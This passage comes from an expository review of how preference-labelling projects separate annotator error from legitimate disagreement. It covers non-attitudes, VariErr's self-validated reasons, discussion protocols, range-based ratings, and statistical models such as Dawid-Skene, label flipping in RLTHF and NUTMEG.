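Survey researchers and psychologists have offered two explanations for why a careful person would give different answers to the same question, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply both to preference data.

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave to the same questions at another time. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that the distribution of answers shifts sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

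The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of options in advance, and instead construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher score on a numerical scale. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to the equivalent 10% mortality rate.

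A constructed preference still carries some information. If an annotator's choice between the rice answers depends on which cook they picture, it still shows what they care about, whereas the choice of someone with no view does not. The two annotators can look identical in the data, however, because both might choose each response half the time.

Two people without opinions who land on opposite responses don't represent two perspectives, even though neither has made an error.

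### Annotators who mean different things by the same word

Some annotators are consistent but interpret the same question differently, which is called measurement non-invariance. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Asking them again would only produce the same labels, as it probably would have with the psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer a 2 for stating the limits of AI.

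To detect differences in how annotators understand the criteria, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups. In one such comparison, differential item functioning, researchers match people from different groups who have similar overall scores and look for items that the groups still answer differently. A preference project would need several items about the same quality to do this. Group comparisons would also miss cases where two people in the same group read a word differently.

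They advise fixing the question when annotators interpret it differently, and representing the disagreement when annotators hold different values. Fixing the question works if the project has a particular meaning in mind and can write it down. But if a developer wants to know what users themselves find helpful, their different interpretations are part of the finding. Replacing "helpful" with "informative" would raise agreement because the question would no longer cover emotional support.

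### Four types of response and four checks

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, each with its own remedy.

| Type | What happened | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference and answered because the task required it | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a preference from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
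| Measurement artifact | The task confused the annotator, or they weren't paying attention | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator expressed a real attitude, perhaps one still taking shape | Train on it, and represent people who differ |

Slips and misreadings are mostly measurement artifacts, which also include faults in the project's design. Removing the label corrects a single misclick, but if a confusing interface caused it, annotators will make more of them.

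The paper proposes four checks:

- Does the annotator give the same answer at a later time? A change suggests a non-attitude.
- Does the answer survive a change of wording? Sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.
- Does it survive a change in the order of presentation? If not, the annotator may be using a shortcut such as picking whatever comes first.
- Do the annotator's answers to different items about the same value fit together?

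A reworded item has to keep the meaning of the original. "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but "Is this response accurate?" can't become "Is this response accurate and complete?", because completeness is a second criterion.

The checks give clues about the type but don't establish it. An annotator can fail the first one through inattention or because their preference is real but unsettled. Passing all four would be good evidence that an annotator's attitude is stable, but not that it is well informed.

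### What the two datasets show

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyzed two existing datasets to see how common inconsistency is. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used embeddings, which represent text as numbers, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

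The PluriHarms figure is too high. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that only three of those pairs made equivalent requests. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, so a careful annotator should have scored it higher. In one of these, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. By the rules in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are cases where the annotator correctly scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. Without them, the inconsistency rate is at most 134 in 673, or 20%.

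The embeddings contributed to this problem, because texts on the same topic can make importantly different requests. Qiu and colleagues found that another embedding model's similarity scores correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of whether two responses meant the same thing.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Annotators' two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (17%). One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. They may have formed a judgement from the wording, but they may also have misread one prompt or moved the slider by mistake.

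Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical, then read and sorted each one.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
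| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases had already shown a gap of 15 points or more, so 57% isn't the share of non-attitudes among all preference labels, or even among all inconsistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can't show how common the types are among consistent responses.

The sorting also depended on each item's content, because the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 inconsistent ratings of subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They present this pattern as evidence that the types capture real distinctions, but the evidence is weak because content helped determine the type.

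Some of the changed scores could also have been reasonable. The paper describes PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, made turn by turn. The same "You're welcome!" might follow excellent advice in one conversation and poor advice in another, so an annotator who had the whole exchange in mind could score it differently. Asking the annotators would have been the best way to find out.

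### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The paper reports that leaving out the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It also reports that annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than annotators above the median did.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, though the abstract describes them as the shift that filtering produces. If the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent one moves the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

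The researchers also measured inconsistency without repeated items. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from grouping that annotator's ratings at random. They counted annotators with a high ratio as inconsistent.

That measure can make an annotator who draws careful distinctions look inconsistent. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, from mild to very graphic. An annotator who rates them all 90 has no variation and looks consistent. One who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a much higher ratio if the two annotators' other ratings vary by a similar amount, even if they would give the same scores next week. The first annotator also has the higher average, 90 against 60. This could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness,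 because people who find nearly everything in a theme harmful have little room to vary.

Even if less consistent annotators are careless more often, they may also have a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, income and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so filtering them out probably wouldn't exclude a whole demographic group. But it could remove the permissive view along with the errors, and the developer would then see a stricter consensus partly because of who remained.

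The flipped verdicts also don't show which verdict was right. In a simulation with panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators took part and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

A fairer filter would start from repeated items. It could drop the labels that annotators fail to reproduce and keep those they do, so someone with permissive but steady views on privacy would stay in the privacy data. The project should then check whether the remaining labels lean further in one direction than the originals and, if they do, find out why before training on them.

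### Objections and an untested benefit

One objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating how noisy each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the types of inconsistency need different treatment, because there is nothing to recover from the response of someone who has no preference, while a constructed preference may be informative as long as the wording stays the same. They accept that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference for A.

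Random slips largely average out in a large dataset, but sensitivity to wording won't if everyone sees the same wording. The paper's main evidence for a systematic effect is the link it reports between inconsistency and permissive ratings, and that link depends on the doubtful measure of variation within themes.

A simpler explanation for the inconsistency is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. People can pass an occasional check and still skim a greeting, and they are probably most tempted to skim items that give them little to think about.

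On cost, they argue that even a small set of repeats is useful, though they don't know how small it can be. They also accept that it is still an open question how common these problems are in other datasets and how they affect finished models.

Most importantly for developers, they haven't shown that filtering or reweighting labels in this way improves a reward model. A developer could test this by training one reward model on all the labels and another on only the labels that annotators reproduced, then comparing how well each predicts new choices. The new choices would have to come from all the annotators, including the inconsistent ones, because filtering the test data in the same way would favor the filtered model even if the filter had removed a real point of view.

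## Asking for reasons and having them checked

Showing an annotator the same item again won't expose a settled false belief, such as the one about leaving cooked rice out for four hours. But if the annotator also has to write down why they chose a response, someone can read the reason and spot the mistake. The annotator may even notice it without being told, after reading a colleague's reason for the same item. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build the VariErr dataset, described in *VARIERR NLI*. In late 2025, Zuo, Plank and Peng wrote in *EVADE* that they knew of no other method designed specifically to tell errors from legitimate variation, though Plank and Peng had also worked on VariErr.

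### Two rounds of judgement

VariErr has 500 items, each a pair of sentences. Annotators decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers drew the pairs from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed, so errors and legitimate variation should both be more common than in ordinary data. The four annotators were Weber-Genzel and three master's students in computational linguistics.

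In the first round, each annotator worked alone, could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could also answer "I don't know", but the researchers set those answers aside, leaving 1,933 labels with reasons. The annotators wrote their reasons while labelling, whereas the assessors who classified causes of disagreement for Sandri and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues had to guess what other people had been thinking.

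At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, without names. They said whether each reason made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgements. An annotator who says yes to their own earlier reason has self-validated it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it self-validated their reason.

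One of their published examples is about preprints, the advertising inserts in newspapers. According to the first sentence, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each one because marginal costs are very low. The second sentence is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Label | Given by | Reason, in short | Who accepted the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Annotator 4 | 5 dollars for a piece of newspaper | Nobody |
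| Neither | Annotator 1 | The text gives only the lowest price | All four |
| Neither | Annotator 3 | The text doesn't give the maximum price | All four |
| Contradicts | Annotator 2 | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Annotators 3 and 4 |

Annotators 4 and 2 rejected their own reasons, so "follows" and "contradicts" count as errors and only "neither" remains. Annotator 2 may have noticed on reading the other reasons that a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ran a peer check, which keeps a reason if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. Two of them accepted the reason for "contradicts", so that label stands under the peer check.

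The other printed example shows how a reason can expose a mistake. In a pair about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose both "follows" and "contradicts", and justified "follows" by writing that the speaker doesn't understand, though neither sentence has a speaker. The reason seems to belong to a different item, and all four annotators rejected it. Without the reason, the label would have looked like an odd but possible reading.

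### Counting errors by label and by reason

| Labels included | Labels with reasons | Distinct labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author confirmed the reason | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Those whose reason passed the peer check | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

A distinct label is one answer to one item, counted once no matter how many annotators gave it. The number of distinct labels fell from 878 to 749 when annotators checked their own reasons, so 129 (15%) were errors. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets of labels.

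Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. These can't all be items with an error label, because there were only 129 error labels. They must be the items with at least one reason that its author didn't confirm. There were 221 such reasons, and many of them didn't invalidate the label. For example, all four annotators said the Jesuit sentences contradict each other. One of them later answered "I don't know" about their own reason, which mentioned only territory and not conversion, but the other three confirmed theirs, so the label survived. Quoting 188 in 500 as the share of items with a wrong label is therefore an overstatement, because the true share is at most 26%.

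The peer check removes labels that colleagues find unconvincing, so the remaining labels are necessarily closer to what the colleagues would say. This makes the agreement of 0.69 a poor sign of quality. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, because annotators could have confirmed all their own dissenting labels and left agreement unchanged.

Authors and peers also rejected different reasons. For "neither", authors did not confirm 61 reasons and peers rejected 118, but only 26 reasons were in both groups. Authors confirmed the other 92 that peers rejected. A project that relied on peers' judgments instead of asking authors to recheck their own reasons would therefore have deleted many labels that their authors still endorsed.

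### Who takes a label back

Some annotators are much more willing than others to admit a mistake. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed VariErr with a statistical model that splits the variation in withdrawals between items and annotators. Almost none of it came from the items. They estimate that an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical than average would reject about 21% of their own reasons, and an annotator one standard deviation less self-critical about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but the difference is large enough to matter. A project that deletes every withdrawn label will delete the most labels from its most self-critical annotators, who may well be its most careful.

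The model's results also depend heavily on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error that clear items had. This is partly circular, since they identified ambiguous items from the labels themselves. When they counted only labels that the annotators who gave them later withdrew, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of an error than clear ones. Annotators tended to stand by their readings of ambiguous items, as we would expect if those readings were legitimate.

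The annotators also differed in how strictly they judged everyone's reasons, including their own. A typical reason had about a 90% chance of approval, but it would have about a 76% chance with a strict annotator and 97% with a lenient one. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues read this as a sign of shared interpretations, but grant that shared shortcuts or training could produce it. Their 16 pairings include the four in which annotators judge themselves, so some of the effect may come from annotators favoring their own reasons.

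Conformity could instead lead annotators to withdraw reasons they would otherwise have kept. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed names to reduce group pressure, but an annotator who sees four reasons for "contradicts" and one for "follows" can still tell which label is in the minority. No group of annotators reviewed their own reasons alone, so we can't tell how many of the 221 they would have withdrawn without seeing anyone else's. A project could find out by showing annotators their own reason first, recording whether they still accept it, and only then showing the rest. If an annotator then changes their mind, the project can ask which reason persuaded them.

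Self-validation is also a lenient test. In Abercrombie and colleagues' two-week retest, annotators changed their answers on about 27% of inference items, whereas VariErr's annotators failed to confirm only 11% of their reasons. The studies used different items and annotators, but they also asked different questions. Someone can find their old reason sensible and still choose a different answer, so confirming a reason is weak evidence that a preference is stable.

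### Ranking labels by how suspect they are

Since the second round is expensive, Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether cheaper methods could find the same 129 errors. They had each method rank the 878 distinct labels from most to least suspect, then scored the rankings by average precision. This score is 100 if all the errors come first, and about equal to the percentage of labels that are errors if the order is random.

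| Method (2024) | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Training dynamics | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 31.3 | 46 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| Peers' approvals of the reasons | 46.5 | 47 |
| Label counts, with ties broken by training dynamics | 50.4 | Not reported |

The training-dynamics method trains a small language model on the labels and tracks the probability the model assigns to each one during training. If the probability stays low, the label doesn't fit the patterns in the others, and the method ranks it as suspect. Unlike GPT-4, the small model isn't given the reasons for the labels.

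Label counts identify errors so well partly because of how the researchers defined an error. A label counts as an error only if every annotator who chose it withdraws it. If each annotator has an 11% chance of withdrawing a label and they decide independently, a label chosen by one annotator has an 11% chance of being an error, while a label chosen by two has about a 1% chance. The least popular labels would therefore be errors most often even if annotators in the minority were as careful as everyone else.

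The false alarms matter more for legitimate disagreement. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspect, 46 were errors and 54 were valid. At most 11 of the valid labels came from items with only one valid label, so at least 43 came from items where the annotators' self-validated answers still differed. Deleting all 100 would have removed nearly as much legitimate variation as error.

Zuo and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which both wrote and judged the reasons. The best reached an average precision of 26.8, below GPT-4's 31.3, but GPT-4 was given reasons written by people. All four models are well behind current ones, which might do much better.

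The researchers also tested whether removing errors improves training. They trained two small models to predict how 100 annotators had divided over other sentence pairs. When they removed the labels that VariErr's annotators had withdrawn from the training data, both models' predictions got worse. Their KL divergence from the actual division, where 0 is a perfect match, rose from about 0.17 to 0.25. This doesn't show that the withdrawn labels were good. The researchers gave each remaining label on an item equal weight, so removing one of two labels turns an even split into a certainty, and KL divergence heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. The 100 annotators will also have made mistakes, and a model scored against their answers does better if it predicts those too.

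Removing the labels that the language models rejected improved predictions of the most popular answer, but it matched the full distribution of answers better than the uncleaned labels did in only one of 24 comparisons. This cleaning therefore offers little benefit to anyone training a model to represent disagreement.

### Whether the written reason is the real one

People can choose a label on impulse and then write a sensible reason that colleagues would approve, so a plausible reason can be weak evidence for a label. Zuo and colleagues told four language models to write nothing for a label they couldn't reasonably justify, but three of them wrote reasons for all three labels on every pair, and the fourth came close. People had justified an average of 1.76 labels per pair. When the models scored their reasons one at a time, their average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 out of 1. When they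 saw the rival reasons for the same pair alongside, the averages fell to between 0.38 and 0.70. Comparing rival reasons seems to make the check more demanding, which supports VariErr's decision to show them all together.

If annotators made up each reason on the spot, we might expect their reasons to have little in common from one item to the next. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on VariErr by training a program to tell which of the four annotators had given a label and reason. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, the program was right about 57% of the time from a single label and reason, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 by the same annotator. The result was even clearer on a second dataset, in which four annotators rated how closely sentences paraphrase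 each other.

So annotators have stable habits, but these may be habits of writing as much as of thought. Some wrote longer reasons or used more words like "may" and "might". They also differed in how often they chose each label, and the program had access to that information. Someone who invents reasons will probably do so in a recognizable style. Chen and colleagues didn't ask annotators to explain the same item twice, which would have been a better test of whether a particular reason was the real one.

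The result does suggest that reasons are more useful when compared across an annotator's choices than when judged one at a time. An annotator who writes "more complete" under dozens of choices, whatever the topic, probably likes detail. A single "more complete" under a pair containing an obvious mistake could reflect the same preference, or the annotator could have stopped reading.

### Settling disagreements by discussion

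Annotators can argue with each other instead of writing a reason and reviewing it weeks later. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had annotators discuss their disagreements to find out which ones could be resolved. They gave annotators two tasks, one with an objective answer (whether a text states a particular relation) and one without (whether a text is sarcastic).

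Annotators first labelled ten texts alone, highlighted their evidence and predicted whether others would agree. If they expected disagreement, they chose its likely causes from a list, including missing context, details that others could easily overlook, and personal taste. The researchers then put them in groups of three, in which one annotator disagreed with the other two, for two rounds of text chat. Afterwards each annotator privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".

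Several features of the design guard against false consensus. Annotators used pseudonyms and gave their final answers before seeing anyone else's. Annotators with few disagreements to discuss got other texts to label instead, so they had nothing to gain by guessing the popular answer at the start. The "irresolvable" option let them stop arguing without giving in. Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion can make answers more accurate, and that whether a group resolves a case depends on the task, how much its members disagreed at the start and why, and the amount and quality of the discussion.

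Suppose three of the rice annotators discussed their answers. The first caught the four-hour figure and chose A, the second missed it, and the third saw it but preferred B for its detail. The first points out the figure, and the second checks it and switches to A. The third already knew about it, and can keep B or answer "irresolvable". The conversation changes one vote with a fact and shows that the remaining disagreement is about how much the mistake matters. But the first annotator could instead have given up because the other two sounded sure of themselves. The transcript matters more than the final vote because only the transcript shows whether anyone produced a fact.

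Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, aim for complete consensus. They hold that, unless a project sets out to collect different viewpoints, disagreement is a sign of a badly designed or badly described task. Annotators agree on the meaning of the key terms before they start, label alone, and then trace every disagreement to one of five sources:

- The task or guidelines are unclear, so the project rewrites them and may have to repeat the labelling.
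- Annotators have different background knowledge, so they go back and agree on the concepts again.
- An annotator has labelled two equivalent items differently, and decides which label to change.
- Annotators read the same passage differently, and each tries to convince the others with reasons.
- An annotator has made a simple mistake and, if they agree that it was one, corrects it.

In one test, philosophers judged how relevant paragraphs by W. V. O. Quine were to his theory of knowledge. Their kappa was about 0.65 before discussion and 1 afterwards. In another, annotators judged whether articles on the history of philosophy explained how their sources were chosen. Kappa was initially about 0.71, and the annotators again resolved every disagreement. They attributed 62% of the disagreements to inconsistent labelling, 21% to unclear instructions, 10% to differences in expertise and 7% to simple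 mistakes.

By this count, more than two thirds of the disagreements were slips or inconsistencies, compared with the 0.5% that Sandri and colleagues' linguist called sloppy. The tasks are very different, and checking whether an article states its criteria leaves less room for opinion than judging whether a tweet is offensive. But the method probably matters too, because annotators can admit a slip that an outside reader would miss.

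However, a procedure that always ends in agreement can't measure how much disagreement is legitimate. In one of the Quine cases, one annotator thought Quine was defending a view he mentions, and the other two persuaded the annotator that the passage doesn't clearly say so. That seems like a good reason to change, but a tired or junior annotator might have given in to two colleagues without a good reason, and kappa would still be 1. Oortwijn and colleagues do reject settling disputes by majority vote or by appointing someone to decide, and they recommend a label for ambiguous items. Their procedure suits projects with a written standard. They exempt projects that collect viewpoints, which would include asking people which response they would rather receive.

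### Different remedies for ambiguity and disagreement

Discussion wastes time if annotators are unsure what an item means, and extra context does little for people who understand it but still disagree. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measures ambiguity and disagreement separately and applies a different remedy to each. Each annotator marks the range of scores they would accept instead of giving a single score. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, and their overlap, compared with what chance would produce, measures disagreement.

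Suppose two annotators each mark a range on a scale from 0 to 10. If they mark 2–4 and 3–5, half of each range overlaps, a score of 0.5. Ranges of that width placed at random would overlap by about 0.2, so the annotators' agreement is 0.3 above chance. If they mark 2–4 and 7–9, the ranges don't overlap and agreement is 0.2 below chance, because both annotators are sure of different answers. If they mark 1–8 and 2–9, they mostly agree, but neither is sure.

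Chen and Zhang tried this by having annotators rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. They recruited 150 annotators. Five rated each item with no help, five with added context, and five with added guidelines. The context was an example sentence for each word, or the comment that each Wikipedia comment replied to. Forty other people discussed the items in small groups and wrote the guidelines, such as "Antonyms (light/dark, good/evil) are similar."

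For the most ambiguous tenth of the items, context narrowed the ranges by 21% for words and 26% for comments. For the most disputed tenth, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for words and 11% for comments. Each tenth is only five items out of 50, and regression to the mean probably explains part of these reductions. But it should have produced equal reductions when the remedies were swapped. Instead, context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the unclear ones. This is some evidence that ambiguity and disagreement are distinct problems.

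The remedies also had side effects. Guidelines made the most disputed word pairs significantly more ambiguous, perhaps because annotators had more kinds of similarity to consider. Providing context for every item reduced ambiguity but raised disagreement by 2% for words and 4% for comments, though neither increase met the researchers' threshold for significance. When they simulated applying each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it, ambiguity and disagreement both fell on average, but the overall improvement could have been due to chance.

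Chen and Zhang designed the method for uncertainty that doesn't come from error, and it can't detect error. An annotator who overlooked the four hours would mark a narrow range near the B end of the scale, and so would one who saw the figure and prefers detail. The method would send the item to discussion. The resulting guideline might well explain to future annotators how to weigh safety against detail, but it wouldn't show which of the original labels came from an oversight.

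Live discussion also takes money and time. Chen and Zhang paid the 40 participants $20 each, before bonuses, and got 11 guidelines. Schaekermann and colleagues' annotators had to come back at fixed times for four consecutive hours. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), like similar proposals, tries to avoid this. It suggests that annotators deliberate with a language model in their own time. That would remove the pressure of being outnumbered, but a persuasive model could still lead an annotator to abandon a sound label.

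### Moving the check to preference labels

Nobody appears to have run VariErr's two rounds on preference pairs. Weber-Genzel et al. expect the method to work for other tasks but say they can't be sure without trying it. Zuo et al. and Chew et al. used the same 500 sentence pairs, and Chen et al. added only the paraphrase ratings.

VariErr's rule for errors would need to change first. Three annotators chose B for the rice item, and the one who noticed the wrong figure but valued the detail would confirm their reason. Under the rule, that confirmation makes B a valid label for the item, so the check would find no error, even though two of the three labels for B were mistakes. This matters little if a project only wants to know which answers are defensible. But a reward model learns from how many people chose each response, so a preference project has to check each annotator's label separately.

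Asking peers whether an annotator's reason makes sense is less useful for preference labels than for inference labels. A reason for an inference label can fail because its logic is bad, but "I like short answers" is a sensible reason for preferring response A even if no one else shares the taste, so peers shouldn't reject it. They can still catch two kinds of mistake. The reason may contradict the label, such as "I only wanted the number" written under the longer response, B, which would reveal the misclick to anyone who read it. Or the reason may rest on a false claim, such as "B's advice is all correct" when it isn't. A project would do better to ask peers whether the reason fits the choice and whether its facts are right, not whether they find it convincing.

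Some of the reasons annotators give will be misleading however the question is worded, because annotators, like Lin and colleagues' experts, can't always say what influenced them. An annotator who chose B because it looked thorough may write "more accurate", and a colleague who checks the facts would then report an error that didn't affect the choice. If the annotator still chooses B after seeing the correct figure, the choice didn't depend on the incorrect claim.

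VariErr's annotators each spent about 26 hours on the opening round and 15 on the review. Together they spent 164 hours, or about 20 minutes per item. At that rate, 10,000 items would take about 3,300 hours, and chatbot responses would need more time because they take longer to read than a pair of sentences. A project could check only the items on which annotators picked opposite responses. If these made up 39% of the items, as in MultiPref, the total would fall to about 1,300 hours. The project should still check some items on which everyone agreed, because five annotators can all overlook the same line.

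## Statistical models that separate noise from group perspectives

Asking annotators to recheck thousands of items is expensive, and they may be impossible to reach by the time someone wants to clean the dataset. Statistical models need only the labels and a record of who gave each one. They compare each annotator's choices across many items to estimate which are mistakes. The estimate depends heavily on whether the model allows an item to have more than one right label.

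### One hidden answer per item

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979. It assumes that every item has a single, unobserved true label and that every annotator has a table of error rates. The method starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving accurate annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method can therefore choose the label that a minority picked. If one annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B, the odds are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1 in favor of A. But as Xu and Jurgens explain, disagreement in such models can only reflect unreliable annotators, not an item with two good answers. Someone who likes short answers on a project where most people like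 long ones will get a low reliability score, and their vote will then count for less even on an item where they alone noticed a false statement.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that "a latent true preference exists" for each pair of responses. They say this is meant to summarize conflicting labels, not to force a single objectively correct answer, but they still have to treat some answer as correct to calculate error rates. Each annotator gets a three-by-three table of the probabilities of answering A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, B or a tie. An annotator who avoids committing will have high numbers in the column for ties. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of matching the true preference.

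The method drops items whose estimated true preference is a tie, and weights the rest by how far the reliable annotators agree:

weight = (tanh(1 − H) + 1) / 2

H is the entropy of the votes for A and B, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. A unanimous item gets a weight of 0.88, and an item with a 3 to 2 split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. The contested item therefore has almost 60% as much influence as the unanimous one.

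Dropping ties probably matters more for legitimate disagreement. Ordinary voting produced ties on about 12% of items in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while the new method produced them on 29% and 32%. Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous items where a simple vote had forced a decision. Some could equally be items where two groups of annotators had firm, opposite preferences. Dropping those items avoids teaching the model a false consensus but discards both groups' preferences.

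Huang and colleagues tested two datasets, three training methods and two base models, taking three benchmark scores for each combination. Of the 36 scores, 32 rose with the new method, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest gains came with a training method that had been performing badly. On one benchmark, Llama 3 won 36.9% of comparisons before any preference training, 6.1% after ordinary training on HelpSteer2, and 26.1% after training with the new method.

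The HelpSteer2 results also cast doubt on the idea that the method works by identifying unreliable people. That dataset doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator. This reduced a pool of roughly 1,000 people to six "annotators" with reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. They point out that the six differ systematically in how they score, but each probably combines labels from many people, so the method can't identify a careless individual. The gains may have come mostly from dropping or down-weighting the items the panel disagreed on.

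### What a better model proves about the labels

Some researchers go further and reverse the labels they distrust. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the human labels in two preference datasets, then flipped the label wherever the model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers (very roughly 40,000) and 20% in a set of summary comparisons (very roughly 19,000). They used the flipped labels as ground truth in all their experiments.

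To justify flipping labels, Xu and colleagues trained one language model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones, then compared each with a model that had no preference training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers to 4,000 test prompts per dataset. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic's data and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. They conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong.

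The gain on the summaries is small enough to be chance, but the other gain probably isn't. Even so, it doesn't show that the flipped labels were mistakes, because the judge's instructions asked for concise answers and for "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". Suppose 75% of careful annotators prefer short answers and 25% prefer detailed ones. A reward model trained on their labels will tend to favor short answers, and flipping the labels that contradict its scores will turn votes for detail into votes for brevity. A language model trained on the flipped labels will then write shorter answers and win more often, even though no annotator made an error.

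Huang and colleagues' benchmarks also rely on language models as judges. Zhang and colleagues tested the judging prompt from one of them, Arena-Hard, on MultiPref items. The judge named a winner on 73.1% of the items where annotators agreed on a preference and on 73.8% of those where their preferences diverged. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge picked the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A training method can therefore raise a model's score on such a benchmark by making the model favor one side of a legitimate disagreement more strongly.

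A direct test would be to show a sample of the flipped labels to the annotators who gave them, or to new annotators who have the facts, and count how many they call mistakes. Without such a test, an estimated error rate is hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in public preference datasets as ranging from minor to nearly 50%. When annotators choose between two responses, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. At the top of that range, either the annotators were choosing almost at random, or the method that flagged their labels applied a different standard from theirs. The paper also observes that such noise tends to concentrate in complex or ambiguous prompts, where careful people have the most reason to differ.

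### A true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep the hidden true label but give each group of annotators its own. The groups might be men and women, or people of different ages. Their model assumes that labels arise as follows:

1. Each group has one true label for the item. Before seeing any data, the model treats all the possible labels as equally likely.
2. Each annotator either tries to answer the item properly or doesn't. The probability that they try, θ, is their competence.
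3. An annotator who tries always gives their group's true label.
4. An annotator who doesn't try "spams", which means that their label follows a personal habit, such as nearly always clicking the left response. It matches the group's label only by chance.

Fitting the model means inferring the most plausible true labels, annotator competences and annotator habits from the recorded labels. "Spam" here means any departure from the group's label, including honest slips. The model also starts from the assumption that most annotators are either very competent or hardly competent at all.

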